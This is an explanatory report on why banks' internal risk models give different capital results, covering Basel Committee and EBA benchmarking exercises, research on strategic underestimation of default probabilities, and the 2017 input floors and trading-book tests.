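VaR results have moved much closer together since 2021. The EBA attributes this partly to clearer instructions and better data, and partly to calmer markets. It attributes the 2021 peak to the Covid pandemic, which made markets more volatile and so increased both banks' risk estimates and the differences between them. Similarly, the Basel Committee found that results for equities and commodities varied more in Phase 2, which followed a more volatile period, than in Phase 1. If this pattern holds, the models' results will diverge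 again when markets become turbulent, which is also when banks are most likely to need the capital.

Misunderstood instructions explain little of the remaining disagreement. In 2025 the banks largely agreed on what the instruments were worth, with an average dispersion of 1% to 3% for every asset class except commodities, where it was 14%. They disagreed much more about how much the same instruments might lose.

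Like the Committee, the EBA also calculates its own VaR figures from banks' daily profits and losses. In 2025 these figures had an average dispersion of 13%, leaving out commodities, compared with 14% for the VaR that banks reported. The EBA's calculation includes only banks that apply past price movements to their current positions, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same banks. Still, the small difference fits the Committee's finding that most of the disagreement arises before the final statistical steps.

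For stressed VaR, much of the variation comes from the choice of stress period. Among the 22 banks that used 2008–2009, dispersion was 18% for equities instead of 32%, and 11% for currencies instead of 26%. The test itself may cause part of this variation, because each bank chooses the year that would be worst for its own portfolio, and that year may not be the worst for the EBA's hypothetical positions.

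To estimate the effect on capital, the EBA multiplies VaR and stressed VaR by each bank's multipliers and adds the results, leaving out the incremental risk charge. Dispersion averaged about 21% in 2025. Supervisors had set multipliers above the minimum for 31 of the 43 banks, with an average of 3.56 and a maximum of 5.63. Setting every multiplier to 3 reduced the dispersion only to 19%. Limiting the comparison to banks with the same stress period did not reduce it further, although the EBA warns that the smaller sample makes this result less reliable.

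The EBA then asked national supervisors whether the banks' deviations were justified, and received answers for 39 banks. The supervisors saw no deviation at 25 banks and considered the deviations justified at 12, often because of differences in method. They found an unjustified underestimate at one bank and an unjustified overestimate at another. These answers are only partly reassuring, because the supervisors had approved the models they were judging.

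Dispersion was lower, at 8%, for the main part of the new standardised approach. In this part, banks still calculate how sensitive their positions are to market prices, but the rules set the risk weights. The EBA expects most banks that now use internal models for market risk to switch to the standardised approach when the new trading-book rules take effect, so it collected no data on internal models for its 2026 exercise. It plans to include the new generation of models in 2027.

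## Tests that asked banks to rate the same borrowers

Most banks take more risk by lending than by trading, so disagreement about the risk of loans can distort their capital ratios more. In July 2013, six months after its first results for trading portfolios, the Basel Committee published *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, a study of loans and other banking-book assets at banks that used the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The study drew on supervisors' data about the actual assets of more than 100 major banks. The Committee also asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers.

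### What the banks held

A bank's average risk weight is its risk-weighted assets (RWA) divided by its total exposures. The Basel Committee found that these averages varied considerably from bank to bank. Most of the variation was risk-based, meaning that it came from differences in the mix of assets banks held, and the rules are meant to produce variation of this kind. But a material part was practice-based, meaning that it came from differences in how banks and supervisors measure risk.

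The split is hard to make from data on real assets. Suppose a mortgage bank has 90% of its lending in home loans and 10% in company loans, while a business bank has the reverse. At rulebook weights of 30% for home loans and 100% for company loans, their average risk weights are 37% and 93%. The 56 percentage point gap comes entirely from what they hold.

Now the mortgage bank adopts a model that gives its home loans a weight of 15%. Its average falls to 23.5%, and the gap grows to 69.5 points. The mix of loans still explains 56 of those points, or about four-fifths. The other 13.5 points are practice-based if the model is too lenient, but risk-based if this bank's home loans are safer than the rulebook's weight implies.

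### The same ranking at different levels

The 32 banks, from 13 jurisdictions, estimated the probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) for a common set of governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Basel Committee concluded that this disagreement caused the variation in risk weights that came from individual banks' practices.

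Two banks can rank borrowers identically and still need very different amounts of capital. In the example below, the second bank's PD for each company is half the first bank's. Both banks use an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, and the risk weights come from the annex to the Basel II rules.

| | First bank's PD | First bank's risk weight | Second bank's PD | Second bank's risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
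| Company 1 | 0.10% | 29.65% | 0.05% | 19.65% |
| Company 2 | 0.50% | 69.61% | 0.25% | 49.47% |
| Company 3 | 1.00% | 92.32% | 0.50% | 69.61% |
| Company 4 | 2.00% | 114.86% | 1.00% | 92.32% |
| Average | | 76.6% | | 57.8% |

If each company borrows €1 million, the first bank needs about €245,000 of capital and the second about €185,000. If the second bank also estimates an LGD of 30% instead of 45%, its average risk weight falls to 38.5% and its requirement to about €123,000, half the first bank's.

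The agreement on ranking is good evidence that the models contain real information about borrowers. A bank that ranks its borrowers correctly knows which loan applications to refuse and which customers to charge more. But the capital requirement depends on the level of risk. A supervisor who checked only whether a model separated strong borrowers from weak ones would approve the models of both banks in the example.

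Banks' results agreed most for companies and least for governments, though there were notable outliers for each type of borrower. The Committee thought one reason for the differences, especially in LGDs for governments and banks, might be that defaults among the borrowers were rare.

### From risk weights to capital ratios

To show what the disagreement might mean for a whole bank, the Committee converted it into a change in the capital ratio. It assumed that every bank started with a ratio of 10%. It compared each bank's risk weights for the common borrowers with the median bank's, and assumed that the risk weights on the bank's other loans to governments, banks and companies differed from the median by as much. It then recalculated the bank's RWA using the median weights and left everything else unchanged.

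Suppose two banks each have €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of RWA, half of it from loans to governments, banks and companies. For the same borrowers, one bank assigns risk weights a third below the median and the other assigns weights 50% above it.

| | Bank with low weights | Bank with high weights |
|---|---|---|
| RWA from governments, banks and companies, as reported | €50bn | €50bn |
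| The same loans at median weights | €75bn | €33.3bn |
| All other RWA | €50bn | €50bn |
| Total RWA at median weights | €125bn | €83.3bn |
| Capital ratio as reported | 10% | 10% |
| Capital ratio at median weights | 8% | 12% |

Both banks seem to be two percentage points above the 8% minimum. At median weights, the first would be exactly at the minimum and the second would be four points above it.

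These invented banks match the most extreme results in the study, where some outliers' ratios moved by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Arnal and Lannoo note that 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of the benchmark.

The conversion's most important assumption is that a bank's results for the common borrowers are typical of its other loans to governments, banks and companies. Many of the common borrowers were very unlikely to default, and disagreement about PDs affects risk weights most for such borrowers. If a bank's other borrowers are riskier, and its PDs for them differ from the median by the same proportion, the conversion exaggerates the effect on its capital ratio.

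Other assumptions could understate the effect. The conversion leaves household loans unchanged, although banks may disagree about those too. It also keeps capital the same, but a bank that raised its PDs would expect larger losses and might have to deduct more from its capital if its provisions did not cover them.

As in the trading-book tests, the median bank may be wrong. If most banks underestimated the risk of lending to governments, the adjustment would make a more accurate bank's capital ratio look better than it was.

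### Why the trading-book range was wider

In the 2013 trading-book test, the highest capital requirement for one diversified portfolio was 3.1 times the lowest. A movement of two percentage points from a 10% ratio is not directly comparable, because it is for a whole bank, including the assets that the test did not cover.

In the example of the two banks with €10 billion of capital, the bank with high weights gives the common borrowers 2.25 times the other bank's risk weight. Yet the adjusted capital ratios of 12% and 8% differ only by a factor of 1.5, because the adjustment leaves half of each bank's RWA unchanged.

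A disagreement about trading positions has even less effect on the ratio if the trading book is small. Suppose €5 billion of a bank's €100 billion of RWA comes from trading, and another bank's model would triple this to €15 billion. Total RWA would rise to €110 billion, and a 10% capital ratio would fall to 9.1%. At a bank with half its RWA in trading, the same threefold difference would cut the ratio from 10% to 5%.

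### Home loans, credit cards and small businesses

The Committee's 2013 test left out loans to households and small businesses. Banks can easily rate the same large company, because such companies often borrow from several of them. Most families borrow from a few local banks, so large banks in different countries share hardly any of these customers.

The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) used data from 35 large international banks on their actual loans to households and small businesses. According to Banking Day's news report on the study, *BIS at a loss as PDs, LGDs and LVRs diverge*, 19 of the banks were from Europe, nine from Asia and the Pacific and seven from North America, and the data were from late 2014.

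Arnal and Lannoo report that average risk weights for home loans ranged from 5% at one bank to 80% at another. For credit cards and similar credit lines, the range was 11% to 82%.

These ranges do not isolate differences between models, because each bank was measuring its own loans. Under the IRB formula, a home loan gets a risk weight of about 5% if its PD is 0.10% and its LGD is 21%, and about 80% if its PD is 1.7% and its LGD is 45%. A bank that lends small amounts against valuable houses to people with secure jobs might well have the first set of values, and a bank that lends almost the full price to people with irregular incomes might have the second. But two banks with similar customers could also produce these figures if one had a poor model.

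Real loans have an advantage over a common list of borrowers because they have a record of defaults and losses. Among 100,000 home loans, a PD of 0.10% means 100 defaults a year and a PD of 1.7% means 1,700, so a badly wrong estimate should soon become obvious. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Second Report on Risk-weighted Assets* (2016) describes the Committee's method as backtesting, because the Committee compared banks' estimates with actual outcomes.

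Averaged across the banks, PDs matched default rates reasonably well. According to Banking Day, the match was closest for credit cards and weakest for some small-business loans, and at most banks the average PD was higher than the average default rate. A PD is supposed to be an average over good and bad years, so it should be higher than the default rate in a good year, and the gap does not prove that the banks were cautious.

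The Basel Committee found much larger gaps between estimates and outcomes at individual banks than in the average. The good average match suggests that the banks as a group were not badly underestimating defaults, but it does not make their capital ratios comparable. If one bank's PDs are too low and another's are too high, the errors cancel out in the average, but each bank's capital ratio is still wrong.

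LGDs matched actual losses less well than PDs matched defaults, which matters because a loan's risk weight is proportional to its LGD. Some mismatch is expected because the rules require LGDs to reflect a downturn, when banks recover less. This requirement can explain why LGDs are higher than average losses, but it can explain a weak relationship between the two only if the allowance for a downturn varies a lot between banks, either because downturns are worse in some countries or because banks estimate them differently.

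Banking Day also reports that the study found no strong relationship between loan size relative to property value and banks' defaults and losses. This is surprising because the standardised approach uses that measure to set risk weights for home loans. However, comparing banks across 13 countries may hide a relationship that holds within each country, where lenders face the same laws and a similar housing market.

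The Committee thought that local circumstances explained part of the gap between estimates and outcomes. For example, a country's laws affect how quickly a bank can sell a house after a default, and its unemployment benefits affect how many people default. But risk weights also vary within countries. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, reviewed British lenders' home-loan models. Its *Residential mortgage risk weights* (2016) cites a high level of variability in their risk weights and proposes changes to how they model both PD and LGD. Those lenders had different customers, so even this comparison does not fully separate differences in borrowers' risk from differences in how banks model it.

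### Credit lines that borrowers have not yet used

For the 2016 report, the Committee also examined exposure at default, the amount a borrower will owe when it defaults. It used data from 37 banks and covered every type of borrower.

The estimate of exposure at default matters most for credit lines. Suppose a company has borrowed €4 million of a €10 million credit line. The bank must estimate how much of the remaining €6 million the company would draw before defaulting. If it expects 30%, the exposure at default is €5.8 million. If it expects 80%, the exposure is €8.8 million, and the capital requirement is 52% higher even with the same probability of default and loss given default.

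The Basel Committee found that banks' methods varied widely and could contribute materially to the variation in RWA. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks used data about one type of loan to justify estimates for an unrelated type.

The 2013 test of common borrowers could not detect this problem because it compared only PDs and LGDs. Two banks could have given a company the same risk weight in that test and still reported different RWA for the same credit line.

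### More recent evidence from Europe

The Basel Committee has since changed the rules for calculating RWA. According to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, members must fully implement those changes before the Committee can assess the consistency of banks' results again. The European Banking Authority, however, collects data on IRB estimates from EU banks every year.

In its report on the 2025 exercise, the EBA (2026) examined how much estimates differed between banks from 2015 to 2024. PDs moved closer together for some types of loan. Variation in LGDs showed no clear trend, or at most a slight decline. The table shows the standard deviation of banks' average estimates at the end of 2024, as a share of the mean.

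| Type of loan | Number of banks | Variation in PD | Variation in LGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| General company loans, advanced IRB | 42 | 40% | 32% |
| General company loans, foundation IRB | 35 | 94% | 14% |
| Home loans | 63 | 63% | 38% |
| Credit cards and similar credit lines | 29 | 90% | 47% |

Like the 2016 figures, these come from real loans and so include real differences in risk. The EBA found that the amount of collateral explained part of the variation in LGDs. LGDs varied least among banks using the foundation approach for company loans, under which the rules set the LGD. But the PDs of those banks varied more than twice as much as those of banks using the advanced approach, so a common LGD does not guarantee similar risk weights.

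Banks also estimate PDs and LGDs for their financial accounts, and the EBA compared these with the regulatory estimates for the same types of loan. For home loans, the accounting PD was 63% of the regulatory PD at the median bank. Accounting LGDs varied by 112% of their mean, compared with 38% for regulatory LGDs.

Accounting estimates should vary more, because they respond more to current economic conditions. But regulatory estimates also include safety margins, and at the time EU rules required a bank's average LGD for home loans to be at least 10%. Many banks' accounting LGDs were lower than that, so part of the apparent agreement between banks on regulatory LGDs comes from the minimum.

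The margin of caution in PDs may also be shrinking. Default rates on most types of household loan have risen since 2022, and in some cases PDs have risen by less. The EBA expects some delay, because a PD is a long-run average and a few bad years change it only slowly. It still wants supervisors to check that banks include enough bad years in that average.

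## Why the models disagree

Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower's risk because they have seen too few defaults or because the rules let them measure risk in different ways. They may also choose methods that produce low estimates so that they can hold less capital. A supervisor who sees only the estimates may be unable to tell why they differ.

### Too few defaults

Suppose a bank lends to 200 very safe companies and none defaults in ten years. The bank has 2,000 observations, one per company per year. The observed default rate is zero, but the true probability of default (PD) could be higher.

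If every company has the same PD, p, and defaults are independent, the chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − p)^2,000. The 95% upper bound is the PD at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^2,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) ≈ 0.15%

A PD of 0.15% is therefore just compatible with the bank's record. The regulatory minimum of 0.05% is also compatible, since it gives a 37% chance of no defaults. With a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the risk weight is 19.65% at a PD of 0.05% and 37.4% at a PD of 0.15%. If each company owes €10 million, the bank needs about €31 million of capital at the lower PD and €60 million at the higher one.

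To bring the upper bound down to 0.05%, the bank would need about 6,000 observations without a default, which would take 30 years with the same number of companies.

Even this calculation overstates how informative the data are, because companies' defaults are not independent. All 200 companies face the same economy, and the bank has seen only ten years of it, perhaps without a severe recession. The internal ratings-based (IRB) formula accounts for this dependence through its correlation, which is 22% to 24% for PDs this low. With that correlation, and if each year's economy is independent of the last, the upper bound rises to about 0.27%.

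| True PD | Average number of defaults in ten years | Chance of no defaults if independent | Chance of no defaults if correlated | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0 | 37% | 48% | 19.65% |
| 0.15% | 3.0 | 5% | 15% | 37.4% |
| 0.27% | 5.4 | 0.4% | 5% | 51.5% |

If good years tend to follow good years, the range is wider still.

Correlation also makes it harder to check a bank's PDs afterwards, because a recession can make a good model look bad. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, examines how to test PDs at many EU banks. According to a summary by Esposito (2026), the standard binomial test, which treats defaults as independent, classed 16.7% of exposures to small and medium-sized companies as miscalibrated, compared with about 3% under more realistic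 assumptions.

Banks still regard scarce data as a problem. The European Banking Federation, in a 2026 reply to the European Banking Authority, asked for proportionate requirements for loans that rarely default and other lending with little data. But scarce data can explain little of the disagreement about home loans or credit cards, where a large bank sees hundreds of defaults a year.

### Choices that the rules leave open

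Before a bank can count defaults, it has to decide what a default is. Under the Basel rules, a borrower defaults when it is more than 90 days late with a material payment or when the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full. Banks may disagree about which payments are material and which borrowers are unlikely to pay in full. Basel II also let national supervisors extend the 90-day limit to up to 180 days for loans to individuals and public bodies.

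A stricter definition of default can lower the capital requirement. Suppose one bank has a PD of 1% and an LGD of 60%. Another bank with identical loans records twice as many defaults, but the additional borrowers all later repay in full. Its PD is 2% and its LGD is 30%, because it spreads the same losses over twice as many defaults. Both banks expect to lose 0.6% of their lending, but the risk weight is 123% at the first bank and 77% at the second, because the weight is more sensitive to LGD than to PD.

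Banks also choose which data to use. A bank with few defaults of its own may pool records with other banks or use a rating agency's published default rates. Those sources contain more defaults, but the borrowers may differ from the bank's customers.

Because a PD is a long-run average, a bank whose data come mostly from good years has to adjust for the missing recessions. Suppose 0.5% of a group of companies default in an ordinary year and 3% in a recession. A bank that expects a recession every ten years gets a PD of 0.75% and a risk weight of 83%. If it expects one every five years, the PD is 1% and the risk weight is 92%. Banks also differ in how quickly they downgrade borrowers when the economy weakens, so two banks may agree on the ten-year average and still report different PDs this year.

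The rules require banks to add a margin of conservatism when their data are poor, but they leave the size of the margin largely to banks and supervisors. For the 200 safe companies, a bank that used a 75% upper bound instead of a 95% one would get a PD of 0.07% instead of 0.15%, assuming independent defaults. Both figures are higher than the observed default rate, so a bank could call either estimate conservative.

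National supervisors add to the variation by demanding different margins or letting banks keep different loans under the standardised approach. Bruno, Corielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights*, studied 43 large listed banks in 17 European countries from 2008 to 2014. Differences between countries accounted for 77% of the variation in the banks' average risk weights, and differences between years for only 2%. Banks in different countries also make different loans, and some countries had only one bank in the sample, so the 77% does not measure the supervisors' influence. Still, the figures suggest that most of the variation comes from lasting differences rather than changes over time.

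### Do banks underestimate risk on purpose?

Average risk weights tend to fall when a bank gets permission to use IRB. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually got permission. Permission lowered risk-weighted assets (RWA) at the average bank from 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%, enough to raise its capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2%.

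This fall could have an innocent explanation. The bank may have moved into safer assets, its model may measure risk better than the old fixed weights did, or the bank may have made an honest mistake. Mariathasan and Merrouche favour manipulation as part of the explanation because the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where one supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee, and smaller where external audits were stricter. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those that did not use IRB but fell at weakly capitalised banks that did.

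This pattern is consistent with strategic underestimation but does not establish it, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe banks' motives. Few banks published a detailed breakdown of their loans. When the researchers controlled for this breakdown, the average fall was no longer statistically significant in one of their two tests, but the fall at weakly capitalised banks remained.

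Loans that several banks share allow a better comparison because the borrower is the same. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used US supervisory data on such loans from 2010 to 2013. They compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that 15 large banks reported each quarter with the median PD for the same loan. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

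Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (a capital ratio that counts only higher-quality capital) was one percentage point lower, its PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median loan's PD of 0.70%. The link was stronger for large loans and for loans to unlisted companies, about which outsiders know less.

Plosser and Santos also found that the same bank reported lower PDs, relative to its peers, when its own capital ratio was lower. This cannot be explained by weakly capitalised banks always being more optimistic. The PDs of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have set prices using information that they left out of their PDs. The study did not compare PDs with later defaults, so it cannot show that the low estimates were wrong. It is good evidence that a bank's need for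 capital affects its estimates, and indirect evidence that the effect is deliberate.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) were able to compare PDs with defaults. Germany introduced IRB in 2007, but supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose PDs determined its capital requirement and others whose PDs did not. The paper uses the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million to study the PDs that 45 IRB banks reported from 2008 to 2012.

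Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had already moved the loan to IRB. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22% to 29% lower at the bank using IRB, where they affected capital. Yet in all five years, a larger share of IRB loans defaulted than the banks' PDs implied. For the loans still awaiting approval, PDs were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession therefore cannot fully explain why the IRB estimates were too low.

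The gap was largest for the borrowers that seemed safest. In the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that using actual default rates instead of PDs would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of all the IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. When researchers sort loans by reported PD, accidental underestimates collect in the lowest group, so PDs there would look too low even if the errors were random. But random errors would also make PDs in the highest group look too high, and defaults exceeded PDs there as well.

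In the German study, banks underestimated default risk, but they may not have planned to. The PDs on existing loans did not drop when those loans moved to IRB. The underestimation was worse for new loans. In 2010, the gap between actual defaults and PDs was about one percentage point larger for IRB loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before.

The winner's curse could produce this result even if no bank distorts its estimates. Suppose three banks estimate PDs of 0.5%, 1% and 2% for a company whose true PD is 1%. The first bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the customer, so only the lowest estimate enters the data. If this happens often, every bank's loans will be riskier than its model predicts.

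Behn and colleagues accept that this may have played a part. They still think the banks knew their PDs were too low, because the banks charged higher interest rates on IRB loans, averaging 8.8% compared with 7.9% on other loans. A bank that believed its low PDs would have had no obvious reason to charge more. The underestimation was also greater at banks with less capital. Whatever the cause, IRB banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to other German banks after the reform.

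The large gap that Behn and colleagues found for the safest borrowers is weak evidence of strategy, because researchers have used the same theory to explain the opposite pattern. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that capital affected PDs more for risky borrowers, and also treated this as a sign of strategy, because a high PD needs a larger cut to save the same amount. The two studies measured the bias differently, so both patterns may be real.

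Researchers can check a bank's risk estimates for trading positions against each day's losses. At a 99% confidence level, losses should exceed value-at-risk (VaR) on about one trading day in a hundred, however much risk the bank takes. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these exceptions at 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

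An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 overall, but their rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. After controlling for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them in the same quarter, the study found that a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity-to-assets ratio was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

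Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether the banks that lost capital in the crisis also had the worst models. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that has already crossed the threshold has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it, and Begley and colleagues consider it unlikely that model quality changes sharply at that point.

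This is some of the strongest evidence of strategic behaviour, though it depends on an assumption about the models, because a bank with five exceptions may simply have a model that adjusts too slowly to a volatile market. The multiplier also keeps rising until the tenth exception, so the bank still has a reason to be careful.

### Newer evidence for and against

In a 2024 conference paper, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks' reported trading risk differed systematically with their simulation method, holding period and length of price history. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. If these findings hold, a bank can reduce its capital requirement through choices that the rules allow, without entering false data.

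For loans, interest rates again seem to contain information that PDs lack. In *Predicting Credit Deterioration*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, Kärnä and Östling Svensson (2025) matched bank lending with data on the borrowing companies. PDs followed the overall movement of companies into higher risk but explained little of the difference between individual borrowers. Interest rates better predicted severe credit problems, though not moderate ones. Kärnä and Östling Svensson think that PDs partly reflect accounting conventions, so the difference between PDs and interest rates need not come from gaming.

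The best recent evidence for internal models comes from Bruno and colleagues. They compared each bank's average risk weight with the volatility of its assets, which they estimated from its share price. Across all the banks, the two were not significantly related. Among banks that used internal models, however, those with more volatile assets had higher risk weights, and the link was stronger at banks that used the models more. The link also held among weakly capitalised banks and during the financial crisis.

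These results are compatible with the evidence that internal models underestimate risk. If every IRB bank halved its risk weights, the riskiest banks would still have the highest ones, and the link with volatility would remain. Investors can therefore use the risk weights to identify riskier banks, even if those weights make every bank's capital requirement too low.

### The case for letting models differ

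Some of the variation in risk weights reflects real differences in banks' assets, and a rule that removed all variation would remove that part too. Bruno and colleagues found the closest link between risk weights and volatility where banks used advanced IRB for corporate loans. They warn that forcing more of these loans into standard categories could remove useful information.

Differences between banks' models can also make the financial system safer. Suppose ten banks share a model that gives property developers a PD of 0.5% when the true figure is 2%. With an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the model's risk weight is 70% instead of 115%, so every bank has about 39% too little capital for these loans. The low requirement encourages all ten to lend more to developers. When the developers start to default, all the banks run short of capital together and try to sell similar assets,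 with few healthy banks left to buy them. If only three banks had made the mistake, the other seven could have bought the assets and kept lending.

Trading models can cause the same problem even when they are accurate. A sharp fall in prices raises VaR, which raises the capital requirement and may force a bank to sell. If every bank uses the same model, they all sell at once, prices fall further, and VaR rises again. Banks whose models react at different speeds are less likely to sell on the same day.

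This argument supports variation that comes from independent judgement, but not variation that arises because weak banks report less risk. That leaves the least capital at the banks most likely to need it. A range of models also helps little if they all rely on the same few years of data.

Comparing banks could also reduce useful variation. Plosser and Santos warn of a problem like John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", in which entrants win by guessing which faces the others will find prettiest. A bank that expects a supervisor to question unusual PDs may report what it thinks other banks will report. The banks' estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

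### Why identical portfolios cannot reveal gaming

Suppose a supervisor asks two banks to estimate the probability of default for the 200 safe companies, and one answers 0.05% while the other answers 0.15%. The supervisor can't tell from the answers alone why the first bank's estimate is lower. That bank may have better data, it may have made an optimistic assumption in good faith, or it may have tried several defensible methods and kept the one that required the least capital.

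Agreement between the banks would not prove that they were honest either. If every bank halved its PDs, the median would also halve, and each bank would be as far from it in percentage terms as before. The hypothetical portfolio exercise would show no more disagreement than when the estimates were accurate.

The exercise can also miss errors in a bank's real loans, because every bank rates every borrower on the list. In the winner's curse example, the median of the three banks' PD estimates for the company is 1%, which is correct. But only the bank that estimated 0.5% makes the loan, so its capital requirement is based on an estimate that is too low.

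A supervisor needs evidence from outside the exercise to detect gaming. Later defaults can show that estimates were too low, though this may take decades for very safe borrowers. Changes in a bank's estimates as its capital runs down can suggest a motive. The interest rate on a loan gives some idea of how risky the bank thought the borrower was, but Behn and colleagues note that supervisors did not see the rates in individual loan contracts.

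## Restricting and checking banks' models

Supervisors could not tell an honest low estimate from a convenient one, so from 2016 they stopped banks from making some of the estimates and inspected how banks made others.

### The 2016 proposal and the banks' reply

The Basel Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (March 2016) proposed to end the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for loans whose risk banks could not estimate reliably enough. For other loans, it proposed minimum values for banks' estimates and more detailed rules on how to make them. The Committee wanted to reduce variation between banks without significantly raising overall capital requirements.

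Banks would have had to use the standardised approach for loans to banks and other financial firms, and for loans to companies in groups with more than €50 billion of assets. Regulators expected that threshold to affect only about 200 companies, according to *Corporates fear price rises if Basel curbs credit risk models*, a 2016 article in the trade publication Risk.net. For other companies with annual revenue above €200 million, banks could have used only the foundation version of IRB, in which they estimate the probability of default (PD) but not the loss given default (LGD).

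The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association of large financial firms, set out its objections in *Consultative Document, Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016). It accepted that banks find it hard to model borrowers that rarely default, but pointed out that such borrowers are fairly safe. The standardised approach would sort them into three or four groups at most, overstating the risk of the strongest and understating that of the weakest.

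The objection to crude groups is good, but the point about safety is weaker. As with the 200 safe companies, a record without defaults shows that the risk is low but not how low.

For loans to banks and insurers, the IIF suggested a compromise in which each bank's model would assign borrowers to one of a larger number of risk groups, and the rules would set the risk weight for each group. This would use what the models are good at, since the Committee's 2013 test had found that banks ranked borrowers similarly but disagreed about the level of risk. But a bank that assigned borrowers to groups by its own estimates of default probability could still put a borrower in a safer group than other banks did.

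The IIF also wanted banks to pool their data on rare defaults, and it asked the Committee not to settle the minimum values until the European Banking Authority (EBA) had finished its own review of models.

### What the Committee adopted in 2017

The final rules were milder than the proposal. Arnal and Lannoo report that banks lost the advanced version of IRB for loans to financial firms and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, but kept the foundation version for both. The table shows the most model-based method a bank may use for each type of borrower.

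| Borrower | 2016 proposal | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB |
| Companies in groups with assets above €50bn | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB |
| Other companies with annual revenue above €500m | Foundation IRB | Foundation IRB |
| Companies with annual revenue of €200m–€500m | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
| Equities (shares that the bank owns) | Standardised approach | Standardised approach |

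The EBA found that EU banks' lending under foundation IRB rose sharply from the start of 2025, when the EU began applying these rules. Banks can no longer assign different LGDs to the same unsecured loan if the rules affect it, but they can still assign it different PDs.

The 2017 rules also set new input floors, which are minimum values for individual estimates. The Basel Committee requires a PD of at least 0.05% for every company and bank. Where a bank still estimates its own LGDs for companies, they must be at least 25% for unsecured loans. For fully secured loans, the minimum is 0% if the collateral is financial assets, 10% if it is property or unpaid customer invoices, and 15% if it is other physical goods.

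None of these floors applies to loans to governments, even though banks' results differed most on those loans in the 2013 test. For home loans in the EU, the minimum LGD fell from an average of 10% to 5%.

### What an input floor does to a safe borrower

Basel II already set a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies and banks, but no minimum LGD for unsecured loans to companies. Suppose two banks assess the same unsecured 2.5-year loan to a very safe company. The first estimates a PD of 0.03% and an LGD of 10%, and the second estimates 0.10% and 45%.

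| Rules | First bank's risk weight | Second bank's risk weight | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced IRB under Basel II | 3.2% | 29.7% | 9.2 |
| Advanced IRB with the new input floors | 10.9% | 29.7% | 2.7 |
| Foundation IRB with the new PD floor and an LGD of 40% | 17.5% | 26.4% | 1.5 |

If the loan is for €100 million, the floors raise the first bank's capital requirement from about €257,000 to €874,000. The second bank needs about €2.4 million with or without them. Most of the change comes from the LGD floor, which would raise the first bank's risk weight to 8.0% on its own, compared with 4.4% for the PD floor alone.

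The floors on PD and LGD don't affect the risk weight of an ordinary borrower. If one bank estimates a PD of 0.50% and an LGD of 30%, and another estimates 1% and 45% for the same borrower, their risk weights are 46% and 92%. All four estimates are above the floors, so the second bank still needs twice as much capital as the first.

The PD floor is also low compared with the errors that researchers have found. In the German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, the loans that seemed safest defaulted almost nine times as often as the banks had estimated. A floor of 0.05% would have raised some of those PDs a little but left the average far below the default rate. The floor limits the most extreme estimates for the safest borrowers but does little about moderate underestimation.

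### Tighter tests for trading models

Most of the variation in value-at-risk (VaR) in the 2013 trading-book test came from disagreement about past profits and losses. The newer trading-book rules include a test aimed at this problem. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits and losses from its risk model with those from the systems it uses to value its positions. If the two differ too much over a year, the desk must use the standardised approach.

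Each desk must also pass its own backtest. A desk must stop using its model if its losses exceed VaR more than 12 times in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 times at 97.5%. An accurate model would produce two or three such exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5%, so only a very poor model fails.

The rules are also stricter about data. A bank may include a price or interest rate in its main model only if it can observe at least 24 real transactions spread over the year, or 100 in total. For prices or rates with fewer transactions, it must calculate a separate loss under stress and hold capital against that loss.

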